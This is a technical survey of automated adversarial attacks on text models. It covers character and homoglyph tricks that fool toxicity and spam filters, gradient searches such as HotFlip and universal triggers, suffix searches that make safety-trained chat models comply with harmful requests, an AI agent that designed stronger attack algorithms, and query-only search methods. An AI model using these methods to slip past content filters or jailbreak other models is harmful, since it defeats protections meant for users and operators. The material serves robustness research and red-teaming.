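# Automated search for adversarial text inputs, and detecting the odd perturbations it produces

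## What an adversarial input is and how a search for one is set up

An adversarial input is a text that someone has altered so that a language-processing system gives a wrong answer, although the right answer for a human reader has not changed. The alteration, such as an inserted character or a swapped word, is called the perturbation. The systems are mostly classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as spam and not spam, but they also include content filters, translators and the retrieval systems behind search engines. Testers usually write a program to search for adversarial inputs. It changes a text, submits it to the system, records the answer and tries again, often hundreds of times. The resulting texts can look odd, with a Cyrillic letter inside an English word or a nonsense phrase at the end.

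The tricks are older than the neural networks they are now tried on. In 2002 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher showed that Cyrillic letters could spell a web address that looked just like a famous company's. Two years later Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game in which the sender rewrites messages to get past the filter and is penalised for each change. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, credit Papernot's 2016 work with the first adversarial inputs for text, which is fair for neural networks but leaves out earlier attacks on spam filters.

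Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues described a well-known early attack on a commercial system in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They typed insulting phrases into the demonstration page of Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, and altered the insults by hand. Adding a dot between two letters of one insult cut its sentence's score from 86% to 2%, and doubling a letter in another cut the score from 84% to 20%. Perspective resisted random misspellings somewhat better, so the choice of change mattered. A change that worked on a word in one phrase also tended to work on the same word elsewhere, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of altered words once and reuse it. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service has not significantly improved since, though its experiments tested inserted negations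 rather than dots.

### One message, as a computer receives it

The message "Claim your free prize now" has 25 characters, counting the spaces. A computer stores each character as a code point, the number that the Unicode standard gives it. The letter e, for example, is U+0065. Unicode 17.0 covers 172 writing systems, or scripts, according to MultiLingual's *Announcing The Unicode® Standard, Version 17.0*, and some of their letters resemble one another. The Cyrillic letter at U+0435 looks the same as a Latin e in most fonts, which makes the two letters homoglyphs.

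Before a classifier can process the message, a program known as a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here the tokens might simply be the five words. From them the classifier computes a probability for each class, say 0.97 for spam and 0.03 for not spam, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. Now someone replaces the first e of "free" with the Cyrillic one. On the screen nothing has happened. But the vocabulary has no entry for the altered word, so the tokeniser falls back on fragments, perhaps "fr", the lone Cyrillic letter and "e". The classifier's training data contained "free" in thousands of spam messages and that run of fragments in almost none. The spam probability might drop to 0.40, and the message goes through. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

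### The task stated formally

Write x for the original text, f for the model, and C(x) for the set of texts that the permitted changes can produce from x. Write h for the answer that a competent human reader would give. The search begins with a text that the model handles correctly, so f(x) = h(x), and looks for a text x′ such that

- x′ is in C(x),
- f(x′) ≠ f(x), and
- h(x′) = h(x).

Researchers first wrote the definition for small classifiers, but it is still in use. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies it to large language models that classify texts on instruction, without task-specific training. There, a perturbed sentence counts as adversarial if it keeps its meaning but the model misclassifies it.

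Many formal treatments leave out h and rely on C(x) to keep the correct label unchanged. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines C(x) as the set of all texts within k single-character edits of x, and counts any text in that set with a different model output as adversarial. This is usually harmless when k is small, but a single edit can reverse the meaning, as when "the flight is now boarding" becomes "the flight is not boarding". Even a change that preserves the meaning can change the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the classifier's task is to separate modern from Early Modern English.

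### Why the human answer is the hard part

A program can count edits, and it can find f(x′) with one query (a request to the attacked model and the model's answer), but it would need a person at every step to find h(x′). This problem hardly comes up in image recognition, because tiny changes to pixel values produce a picture that nobody can tell apart from the original. Morris and colleagues point out that text has no clear counterpart, since two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable. Homoglyphs and invisible characters (code points that most software does not display) are an exception, at least on a screen, which is a large part of their appeal to attackers.

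To judge changes of wording, researchers use an automatic measure instead of a human reader. A common one runs the original and altered sentences through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and accepts the change if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. *Is BERT Really Robust? (2019)*, which introduced the word-swapping attack TextFooler, included a small check of how well this works, using human raters and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The raters' labels for the altered and original texts agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

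Most of TextFooler's original successes depended on a loose standard for what counts as the same sentence. Morris and colleagues later asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether its changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, below the 4 that stood for "agree". When they tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the share of texts that the attack could flip fell from over 80% to under 20%.

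In the largest of these surveys with human readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read the output of nine word-swapping attacks on review classifiers. They gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different class from the original's. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the perturbations account for roughly 17 percentage points. Results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, readers chose the correct class only 55.4% of the time, where guessing between two classes would give 50%, while for TextFooler they did about as well as on the originals. Participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, a separate failing that matters only if someone reads the text with suspicion.

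*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which built a benchmark from 14 attack methods, found that a much lower share of the generated texts kept their label. At least four of five annotators gave the original label for only around 10% of them. This standard was stricter, and some of the tasks depend on fine logical distinctions. The procedure also favoured texts that changed the predictions of several models at once, and such texts may well be more likely to have changed in meaning. The rate of invalid adversarial inputs therefore varies with the attack and the task, so a tester has to measure it for each combination, with unaltered texts mixed into the set that annotators label.

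Using a large language model to judge whether a perturbed input keeps its original label calls for caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such automated judges with human labels on a different question, whether a model's output under attack is harmful. The judges were on average only slightly better than chance, which inflated attack success rates. Whether they do better at judging if a label is unchanged would have to be tested.

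### Four choices in every search

Published attacks have many names, but they are built from a fairly small set of parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes any attack as a combination of four parts: a goal, a set of transformations, a set of constraints and a search method. The software library of the same name uses this structure, and its current documentation sorts 24 published attacks by these parts. Among them, DeepWordBug edits characters, TextFooler swaps words, Seq2Sick attacks translation systems, and Bad Characters makes changes that a reader cannot see.

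| Attack | Goal | Transformations | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | any wrong class, or a chosen one | insert, delete, substitute or swap characters | limit on character edits | greedy, most influential words first |
| TextFooler | any wrong class | replace a word with a near-synonym | similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence | greedy, most influential words first |
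| Seq2Sick | a translation with every word changed | replace a word with a near-synonym | none listed | greedy, most influential words first |
| Bad Characters | several, for classifiers, translators and name recognisers | homoglyphs, invisible characters, characters that reorder or delete others on screen | none listed | evolutionary |

The goal is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. The two goals are the same for a classifier with two classes, but they differ for a translator. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example in which an attack aimed to get the token "22C" into the German translation of "Save me it's over 100F" and succeeded by changing 100F to 102F. The translation is alarming, but by a strict standard the input is not adversarial, because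 the change alters the meaning of the source sentence.

Transformations generate the candidates. The survey by Roth and colleagues lists about twenty kinds, including keyboard typos, digits for letters, accented letters for plain ones, "cl" for "d", invisible characters, synonyms from a thesaurus, and words that a language model proposes for a blanked-out position. Constraints then rule out some of the candidates. Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds, which concern meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on who is being deceived. For example, someone who submits a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, while people who download a pirated document know that someone has tampered with it and do not mind.

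The search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. A greedy search keeps the best single change at each step and builds on it. An evolutionary search keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones.

Looser constraints make any search method appear more successful. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack that used an evolutionary search, but it also allowed replacements that were less similar to the original words. When Morris and colleagues held the constraints equal, the older search method was more successful. TextAttack's documentation therefore advises against directly comparing the success rates of its ready-made attacks.

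### What the searcher can observe, and how to keep score

With white-box access, the searcher can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each number the model takes in. Huq and Pervin contrast this with black-box access, where the searcher has only inputs and outputs. Black-box access can be divided into score access, where the model returns its probabilities, as Perspective did for Hosseini and colleagues, and hard-label access, where it returns only the decision. Suppose a change to the prize message lowers the spam probability from 0.97 to 0.90. A searcher with score access can see that the change helped and build on it. A searcher with hard-label access still sees only "spam" and learns almost nothing.

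Any single measure of an attack's result can mislead when reported alone. The attack success rate is the share of the model's initially correct predictions that the search flips. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example in which DeepWordBug attacks a classifier of film reviews. The model misjudged 43 of 200 reviews before the attack, leaving 157 to attack. The search flipped 128 of these and failed on 29, for a success rate of 81.5% (128/157). The model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 14.5% (29/200) under attack. On average, the attack made 32.7 queries and changed 15.5% of the words, or about three words in a 19-word review.

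The number of queries matters because each one takes time or money, and a long run of near-identical requests may attract notice. The number varies widely. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) ran the word-swapping attack BERT-Attack against several classifiers. It needed about 62 queries per text to attack one model on single sentences, and 1,744 to attack another on whole news articles. When they let the attack consider twice as many substitutes per word and accept less probable ones, its success rate on those articles rose from 67% to 74%, and the number of queries per article rose to 2,689.

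For the size of the change, the usual measure is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. From "Hello" to "Hallo" the distance is 1, and to "Haloo" it is 2. The competition that Lewoniewski and colleagues entered folded everything except the queries into one score per text:

score = success (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer text)

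Replacing one letter in the 25-character prize message gives 0.96 for the last factor. BLEURT, another language model, computes the factor for meaning, so the score has the same problems as other automatic substitutes for a human reader.

### Why trying everything does not work

The size of C(x) depends heavily on how many characters may be inserted. A message of 100 characters has 101 places for an insertion: one before each character and one at the end. Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, has 172,808 encoded characters (Unicode Consortium, 2026), so there are 101 × 172,808, or about 17.5 million, ways to insert a single character. A program making a thousand queries a second could try them all in just under five hours. For two inserted characters, there are 5,151 ways to choose the places and 172,808² ways to choose the characters, which gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ texts. The same program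 would need nearly 4,900 years to try them all.

Restricting the alphabet makes an exhaustive search feasible only for very few insertions. With the 95 printable characters of basic English text, there are fewer than 10,000 single insertions and about 46 million pairs, but there are 1.5 × 10¹¹ triples, which would take almost five years to query.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues count all single-character edits together by placing an empty slot before, between and after the characters, which turns a text of length n into a row of 2n + 1 positions. Writing a character into an empty slot is an insertion, emptying an occupied position is a deletion, and overwriting a character is a replacement. With an alphabet of m characters, this gives at most (m + 1)(2n + 1) texts at distance 1, close to 35 million for the 100-character message and the whole of Unicode. Each further edit multiplies the bound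 by at least that much. They also cite a 2019 result by Lei and colleagues that finding adversarial inputs for text is NP-hard even for comparatively simple models, so no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

The search is practical because it needs only a perturbation that works, not necessarily the best one. A greedy search tries every single insertion, keeps the best and repeats. Two rounds take about 17.5 million queries each, compared with 10¹⁴ for the exhaustive search. The greedy search may miss a pair of characters that are effective only together. Its 35 million queries per message are still far too many for most purposes, and reducing them further requires knowing where to change the text and which characters or words to try there. With white-box access, an attack can use gradients to estimate both without a separate query for each candidate, as HotFlip does.

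## Searching with the model's gradients

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to a model's input numbers, but nobody can change a letter by a tiny amount. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) got around this for classifiers that read one character at a time. Such a classifier receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. In a three-letter alphabet, *a* would be (1, 0, 0) and *b* would be (0, 1, 0). Replacing *a* with *b* therefore lowers the first number from 1 to 0 and raises the second from 0 to 1, and the gradient has an entry for each of these numbers.

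### From a slope to a letter

An untargeted attack tries to raise the model's loss, J, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. J is often the negative natural logarithm of that probability. When the spam probability of the prize message fell from 0.97 to 0.40 in the invented example above, the loss rose from 0.03 to 0.92.

Write gᵢ(b) for the gradient entry that belongs to character b at position i. It is the slope of the loss as that number starts to rise. If the loss followed a straight line, raising the number for b from 0 to 1 would add gᵢ(b), and lowering the number for a from 1 to 0 would subtract gᵢ(a). Together:

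change in J ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes the slope of the loss stays constant from the original letter to the new one. The slope actually changes along the way, and the points in between (half a, half b) don't correspond to any text, so the estimate can be very inaccurate.

But this estimate takes very little computation. The model computes its answer once (a forward pass) and then its gradient once (a backward pass), which gives the gradient entries for every character at every position. The 25-character prize message allows 25 × 94 = 2,350 replacements with other printable characters. Measuring each one exactly would take 2,350 queries, whereas HotFlip finds the largest difference in the table of gradient entries.

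In a smaller example, again with invented numbers, a filter gives the text "win" a spam probability of 0.90, and the searcher may replace one letter with q, u or v. The gradient entries are as follows.

| Position | Present letter | q | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w: 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | i: −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | n: −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Subtracting the current letter's entry from each candidate's gives nine estimates of the change in loss. The highest is 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5, for q in the second position. The next highest are 1.2 for v in the third position and 0.7 for q in the first. The searcher then submits the three resulting texts to the filter and computes the actual change in loss for each.

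| New text | Estimated rise in loss | Spam probability | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| wqn | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| wiv | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| qin | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The top-ranked edit, "wqn", would still have landed in the spam folder, but the second gets through. The search used three queries and one gradient instead of nine queries, which saves little here but would save a lot with 2,350 candidates. However, the searcher never checks the other six texts, one of which might have been even better. The original HotFlip skips the exact check and ranks edits by the estimate alone.

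### Insertions, deletions and several edits at once

HotFlip stores each word in a row of cells with blank ones at the end, so inserting an x before the z of "prize" takes three replacements: z becomes x, e becomes z, and the first blank becomes e. Deleting the i also takes three, because z, e and a blank each move one cell to the left. HotFlip adds up the estimates for an edit's replacements. Because an edit with more replacements makes a bigger jump, it then divides the sum by the length of the jump, √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. This division made little difference when the method was applied to translation.

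One edit is often not enough. A greedy search would apply the best edit, recompute the gradient and repeat. HotFlip mostly uses a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step (ten in the main experiment) and extends all of them, so an edit that looks second best can still be chosen if it combines well with a later one. It scores a series of edits by adding up their estimates, each taken from the gradient of the text just before that edit. With ten texts and three edits, this takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Measuring every replacement at every stage would take about 70,000 queries for the prize message.

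Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimate by replacing one character in every word of a set of German sentences and comparing the estimated rise in a translation model's loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order. The estimate is good enough to shortlist edits, but not reliable enough to choose the best one. Their beam search adds the exact loss of each partly edited text to the estimate for the next edit only, which worked better than summing estimates.

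### What HotFlip achieved

The main target was a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four subjects. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change up to 10% of an article's characters, but each edit had to produce a word outside the vocabulary, which rules out edits such as "now" to "not". In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label for an article about Soweto from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

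The beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About four in five edits were replacements, and the rest included twice as many deletions as insertions. On the full test set, with replacements only and no threshold, the success rate was 98.16%. Training the classifier on HotFlip's output lowered this to 69.32%, while training on randomly altered texts lowered it only to 95.63%.

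Crowd workers classified 300 altered and 300 unaltered articles, and their median accuracy was only slightly lower on the altered ones (85.71% against 87.49%). This is a much smaller drop than word-swapping attacks caused in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, though the tasks differ. The classifier, however, could mistake a word with one wrong letter for a different word. Its internal representation of "loral", an altered "local", was closest to those of "moral" and "coral".

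Gradients help more with some attack goals than others. The 2018 translation experiments compared gradient-guided edits with random ones. Random edits were nearly as good when the attacker only wanted to spoil a translation, and slightly better for swaps of neighbouring letters in German. Gradients helped much more when the attack had to remove a particular word from the translation. On French sentences, the gradient search changed 1.9 characters per successful attack and made about 2,300 queries, compared with 7.7 characters and about 8,900 queries for the random search. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of gradients, because a search without them can do better than random edits. The running times were also similar, because backward passes and sorting gradient entries take time that a query count leaves out.

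HotFlip did much worse with whole words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar learned representations and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules they could create only 41 adversarial inputs from a set of film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had got right. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) later tested word-level HotFlip against BERT, a widely used language model, on restaurant and shop reviews. It describes HotFlip as free to substitute any word in the vocabulary. HotFlip succeeded on 71.5% of the reviews but changed 14.9% of the words. SemAttack's own method also follows gradients, but it chooses from about 12 candidates per word, made up of typos, dictionary synonyms and words that BERT uses in similar ways. It succeeded on 97.6% of the reviews and changed 4.3% of the words.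 This suggests that a short candidate list need not weaken a gradient search if the candidates are well chosen.

### One text for many inputs

HotFlip runs a new search for every input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for universal triggers, short texts that each change the model's answer on many inputs. An attacker who finds one can share it with people who have no access to the model and no knowledge of gradients.

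Their search begins with a placeholder such as "the the the", puts it in front of each text in a batch, and computes the loss for the wrong answer the attacker wants. It then averages the gradients over the batch, which mostly cancels out effects specific to one review and keeps those shared by many. The models here take words as input and represent each one as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. If a trigger word has the embedding e and a candidate has e′, the estimated change in loss is (e′ − e) · ∇L, where ∇L is the averaged gradient. This is HotFlip's difference applied to embeddings, except that the search now looks for the most negative value, because it is lowering the loss for a wrong answer. The search keeps the most promising candidates for each place in the trigger, measures their exact loss on the batch, and moves on to the next batch.

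For a classifier of film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from the search, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove little. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%.

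The results on inference were more extreme. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the second sentence. They computed gradients on two models, ESIM and DA, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

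| Correct class | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

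One can argue about "nobody", which might lead some readers to see a contradiction too. It is harder to argue that way about "championship".

The triggers also exposed a flaw in the training data. Earlier work had found that certain words in SNLI's second sentences correlate with certain labels, regardless of the first sentence. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. Of all the words in the dataset, "nobody" had the strongest link to contradiction. Most of the other triggers ranked near the top for the label they induced, though some, such as "conspicuous" and "adoptive", ranked in the lowest third. The researchers also took words strongly linked to contradiction straight from the dataset, without using gradients, and put them in front of entailment examples.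 With "no", "tv" or "naked", the DA model's accuracy dropped below 4%. So the models had partly learned to predict the label from single words, and the gradient search had found those same words.

Contradictions were harder to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot create that overlap.

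On a question-answering task, word statistics explained much less. The triggers contained a fixed answer such as "new york" with other words around it, and for "where" questions the attacked model gave that answer 46.7% of the time. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the success rate rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where". The model's answers apparently depended on what looked like a place or a date, and little on the rest of the question.

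Gradient searches often return nonsense such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which would not fool a suspicious reader, and a later section explains why. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) built triggers that succeed and still look natural to people, to show that such attacks can be harder to detect than the 2019 results suggest. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim, because simple rules easily catch ungrammatical triggers. A searcher can also find universal phrases without gradients, using queries alone.

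### Blending the tokens

All of these searches swap one token for another and use the gradient only to guess which replacement to try. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made the input continuous. Their attack keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, instead of a fixed token. If a position is 70% "free" and 30% "complimentary", the model receives 0.7 times the embedding of "free" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "complimentary". Nobody could type such an input, but the probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

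The search can settle on a blend that fools the model even though no real text near it does. To prevent this, the attack uses the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores that determine the probabilities and sharpens the result. Each sample is then close to a single token but still has a usable gradient. A temperature setting controls the sharpening, and at zero the blend would become an ordinary token.

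This set-up lets the attack build its constraints into the quantity that it minimises:

misclassification loss + λ₁ × improbability of the text + λ₂ × difference in meaning

A language model supplies the second term. The third comes from BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in the two texts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each constraint counts. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities and submits them until one fools the target model.

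On news articles, Guo and colleagues cut the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, which uses only queries, cut it to 10.6%. Each adversarial input took about 20 seconds to produce, about as long as with BERT-Attack. Without the improbability term, the attack changed "The European Commission" to "Thecom Commission" in one article. With the term, it changed the phrase to "The eurozone Union", which is made of real words, but the altered article also said that the EU was opening accession talks with Barcelona.

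High similarity scores did not guarantee that the altered text kept its meaning. In an example that the paper presents as a success, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available. The second sentence originally contradicted it by saying that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the model changed its answer from contradiction to entailment. A careful reader might well do the same, in which case the altered text is not an adversarial input.

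The method can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. The tokens it chooses can also change when the text is tokenised again. The attack may choose "jui" and "cy", which join to make "juicy", but when the system receives that word as ordinary text, its tokeniser splits it into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed in this way, with little effect on the attack's success. They computed accuracy on the re-tokenised text, and other tests of token-level attacks should do the same.

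### Shortlisting by gradient, choosing by measurement

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues apply the trigger search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They append a short run of tokens to a request and improve those tokens step by step. At each step, they use the gradient to shortlist promising swaps for every position in the run, then measure the exact loss for a sample of texts with one swap each and keep the best. This is the procedure of the "win" example on a larger scale. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same but chooses one position in advance and compares swaps only there, a difference Zou and colleagues call "seemingly minor".

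As its title suggests, the paper also reported that such texts work on models not used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 openly available models. They ran the search three times on each of several source models or combinations of them. For each resulting text, they compared how often a model responded harmfully with and without it, because a plain success rate would also count harmful answers that the model gives anyway.

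Texts found on one group of models transferred inconsistently, raising the rate for some other models but not the rest. For three of the models, the average increase was zero. Texts found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. The search was unreliable even on the model it targeted, with an average increase of only 4 percentage points for the larger Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that this method does not reliably find transferable texts, not that none exist. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are of limited use today. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

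Shared training data probably explains why "nobody" ruined an SNLI model that had played no part in the search. All three SNLI models had learned from the same sentence pairs and picked up the same shortcuts. Chat models from different developers share less, so there is no particular reason to expect a text that exploits a quirk of one to work on another. Transfer was already weaker on the question-answering task, where the triggers depended less on word statistics. The "where" trigger succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model used to find it, but only 5.9% to 9.4% of the time on three others. When the search used two source models, the success rates on those three went from 5.9% to 30.7%, from 9.4% to 14.4%, and from 9.4% to 8.4%. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a system is robust, because a search run directly on that system may still succeed.

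### An agent that designs the search

The shortlisting method has had more than 30 successors, most of them small variations on it. *Claudini* (first released in March 2026) used an AI agent, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 running in a coding tool, to devise more. The agent works in a loop: it reads the code and results of earlier methods, writes a new variant, runs it on a computing cluster and uses the outcome to plan the next. The agent writes search algorithms and does not write adversarial texts itself.

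To compare algorithms fairly, the researchers had each one search for 15 tokens that make a language model produce a given sequence of 10 random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the results depend only on the quality of the search. Every algorithm had the same budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Counting operations avoids a problem with counting queries in the translation experiments, where fewer queries did not mean less time.

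Published methods often run with settings that nobody has tuned for the task, so the researchers tuned them before comparing them with the agent's. They took the 25 best of 33 existing methods and gave each one 100 trials of Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically. The lowest loss that any of them reached was 1.41. The agent's sixth version beat this, and its 82nd reached a loss about ten times lower. The agent's gains carried over to new target sequences, while Optuna's later gains mostly did not. The agent's best algorithms also performed best on average across five models. A loss ten times lower does not mean ten times as many successes, because the loss is a logarithm of a probability, but the new algorithms also outperformed the published ones against models trained to resist attack.

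Most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly concerned how to get a stuck search moving again. The agent also relied heavily on the library of earlier work. When it started from the 2023 method alone, with internet access but without the other 32 methods, its best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33.

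## Searching with only the model's answers

Companies rarely publish the weights of their commercial models, so an outside tester usually has no gradients. A tester with score access can instead use the probabilities the model returns to guide the search, but has to query the model for each candidate text. If each word of a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of 50 alternatives, there are 51²⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁴, so the tester has to choose which ones to try.

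### Ranking the words first

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler save queries by working in two stages. They first estimate how much the model relies on each word, then try replacements for one word at a time, starting with the most important. To rank the words, the search deletes each one in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. (DeepWordBug puts a placeholder where the word was instead of deleting it.)

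Suppose the spam filter again gives "Claim your free prize now" a spam probability of 0.97. The ranking might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Deleted word | Spam probability | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| your | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| free | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| prize | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| now | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The second stage starts with "free". Suppose that replacing it with "complimentary", "gratis" or "costless" gives a spam probability of 0.81, 0.69 or 0.74. None of these is below 0.5, so the search keeps "gratis", which gives the lowest, and moves on to "prize". Replacing that with "award", "reward" or "trophy" gives 0.58, 0.46 or 0.63, so the model classifies "Claim your gratis reward now" as not spam. The search has used 12 queries: one for the original, five for the ranking and three for each of the two replaced words.

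For the 20-word sentence, querying the original and ranking its words takes 21 queries, and the second stage takes at most 20 × 50 = 1,000. If changing three words is enough, the total is 21 + 3 × 50 = 171. A greedy search without a ranking would try every replacement for every unchanged word in each round, which takes 1,000 + 950 + 900 = 2,850 queries for three words. TextFooler can use even fewer queries than these counts suggest, because it discards replacements that break its constraints before it queries the model. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that TextFooler averages 110 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 733 for reviews of about 215 words.

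Because the ranking tests each word alone, it can underrate words that have the same effect. If either "free" or "prize" is enough for the filter to flag the message, deleting one leaves the other in place, and both words look unimportant. The search also ranks the words only once, although the first replacement may change how much the others matter.

Which of these attacks succeeds more often depends on how many queries the tester allows. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, TextBugger flipped the classifier's label on 33% of reviews within 50 queries, compared with 14% for TextFooler. By 150 queries, TextFooler led by 73% to 63%. TextBugger tries a few character edits per word, while TextFooler may try dozens of synonyms, so TextBugger probably gets through more words when the query limit is low. TextBugger's edits also added several times as many grammatical errors as TextFooler's.

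### Keeping several texts in play

A greedy search never undoes a replacement. Beam search, which HotFlip used with gradients, reduces this problem. But without gradients, every extension requires a query, so a beam of ten texts takes nearly ten times as many queries per round as a greedy search.

In 2018 Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with a population of copies of the original, each with one random word replaced, and scores each copy by the probability the model gives the wrong class. To produce the next generation, it draws pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores. The child takes each word from one parent or the other, so it can combine useful replacements from both, or regain an original word that one parent still has. The algorithm then makes another random replacement in the child. It also keeps the best text of the old generation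 unchanged.

Particle-swarm search, which Yuan Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also keeps a population but has no parents or children. It records the best version of each text so far and the best version found across the whole population. In every round, it copies some words into each text from that text's own best version and some from the overall best, and changes a few at random. The copying moves the population towards what has worked, while the random changes stop it from settling too early. Bad Characters uses differential evolution, another population method, to search for invisible characters.

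In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo and colleagues, who developed TextAttack, compared these searches by varying only the search and the budget while holding the replacements and constraints fixed. They recommend greedy search with word ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam or particle-swarm search otherwise. The advice on long texts is consistent with the query counts, because each extra word adds one query to a ranking, while beam search has to try all of that word's replacements in every text in the beam.

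### When the model returns only a decision

Ranking words by importance doesn't work under hard-label access. Deleting any single word from the prize message leaves the answer at "spam", so all five words have an importance of zero. Most hard-label attacks therefore start from a text that the model already misclassifies. They create it by replacing random words with random synonyms until the answer changes, then put original words back as long as the answer stays wrong.

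For example, "Assert your complimentary reward immediately" might get through the filter. The search then restores the original word "Claim" and keeps it because the message still gets through. When the search restores "free", the filter answers "spam" again, so the search undoes that change. Each query returns only one of two answers, but the answer is informative because this text is close to the point where the decision changes, and a single word can change it.

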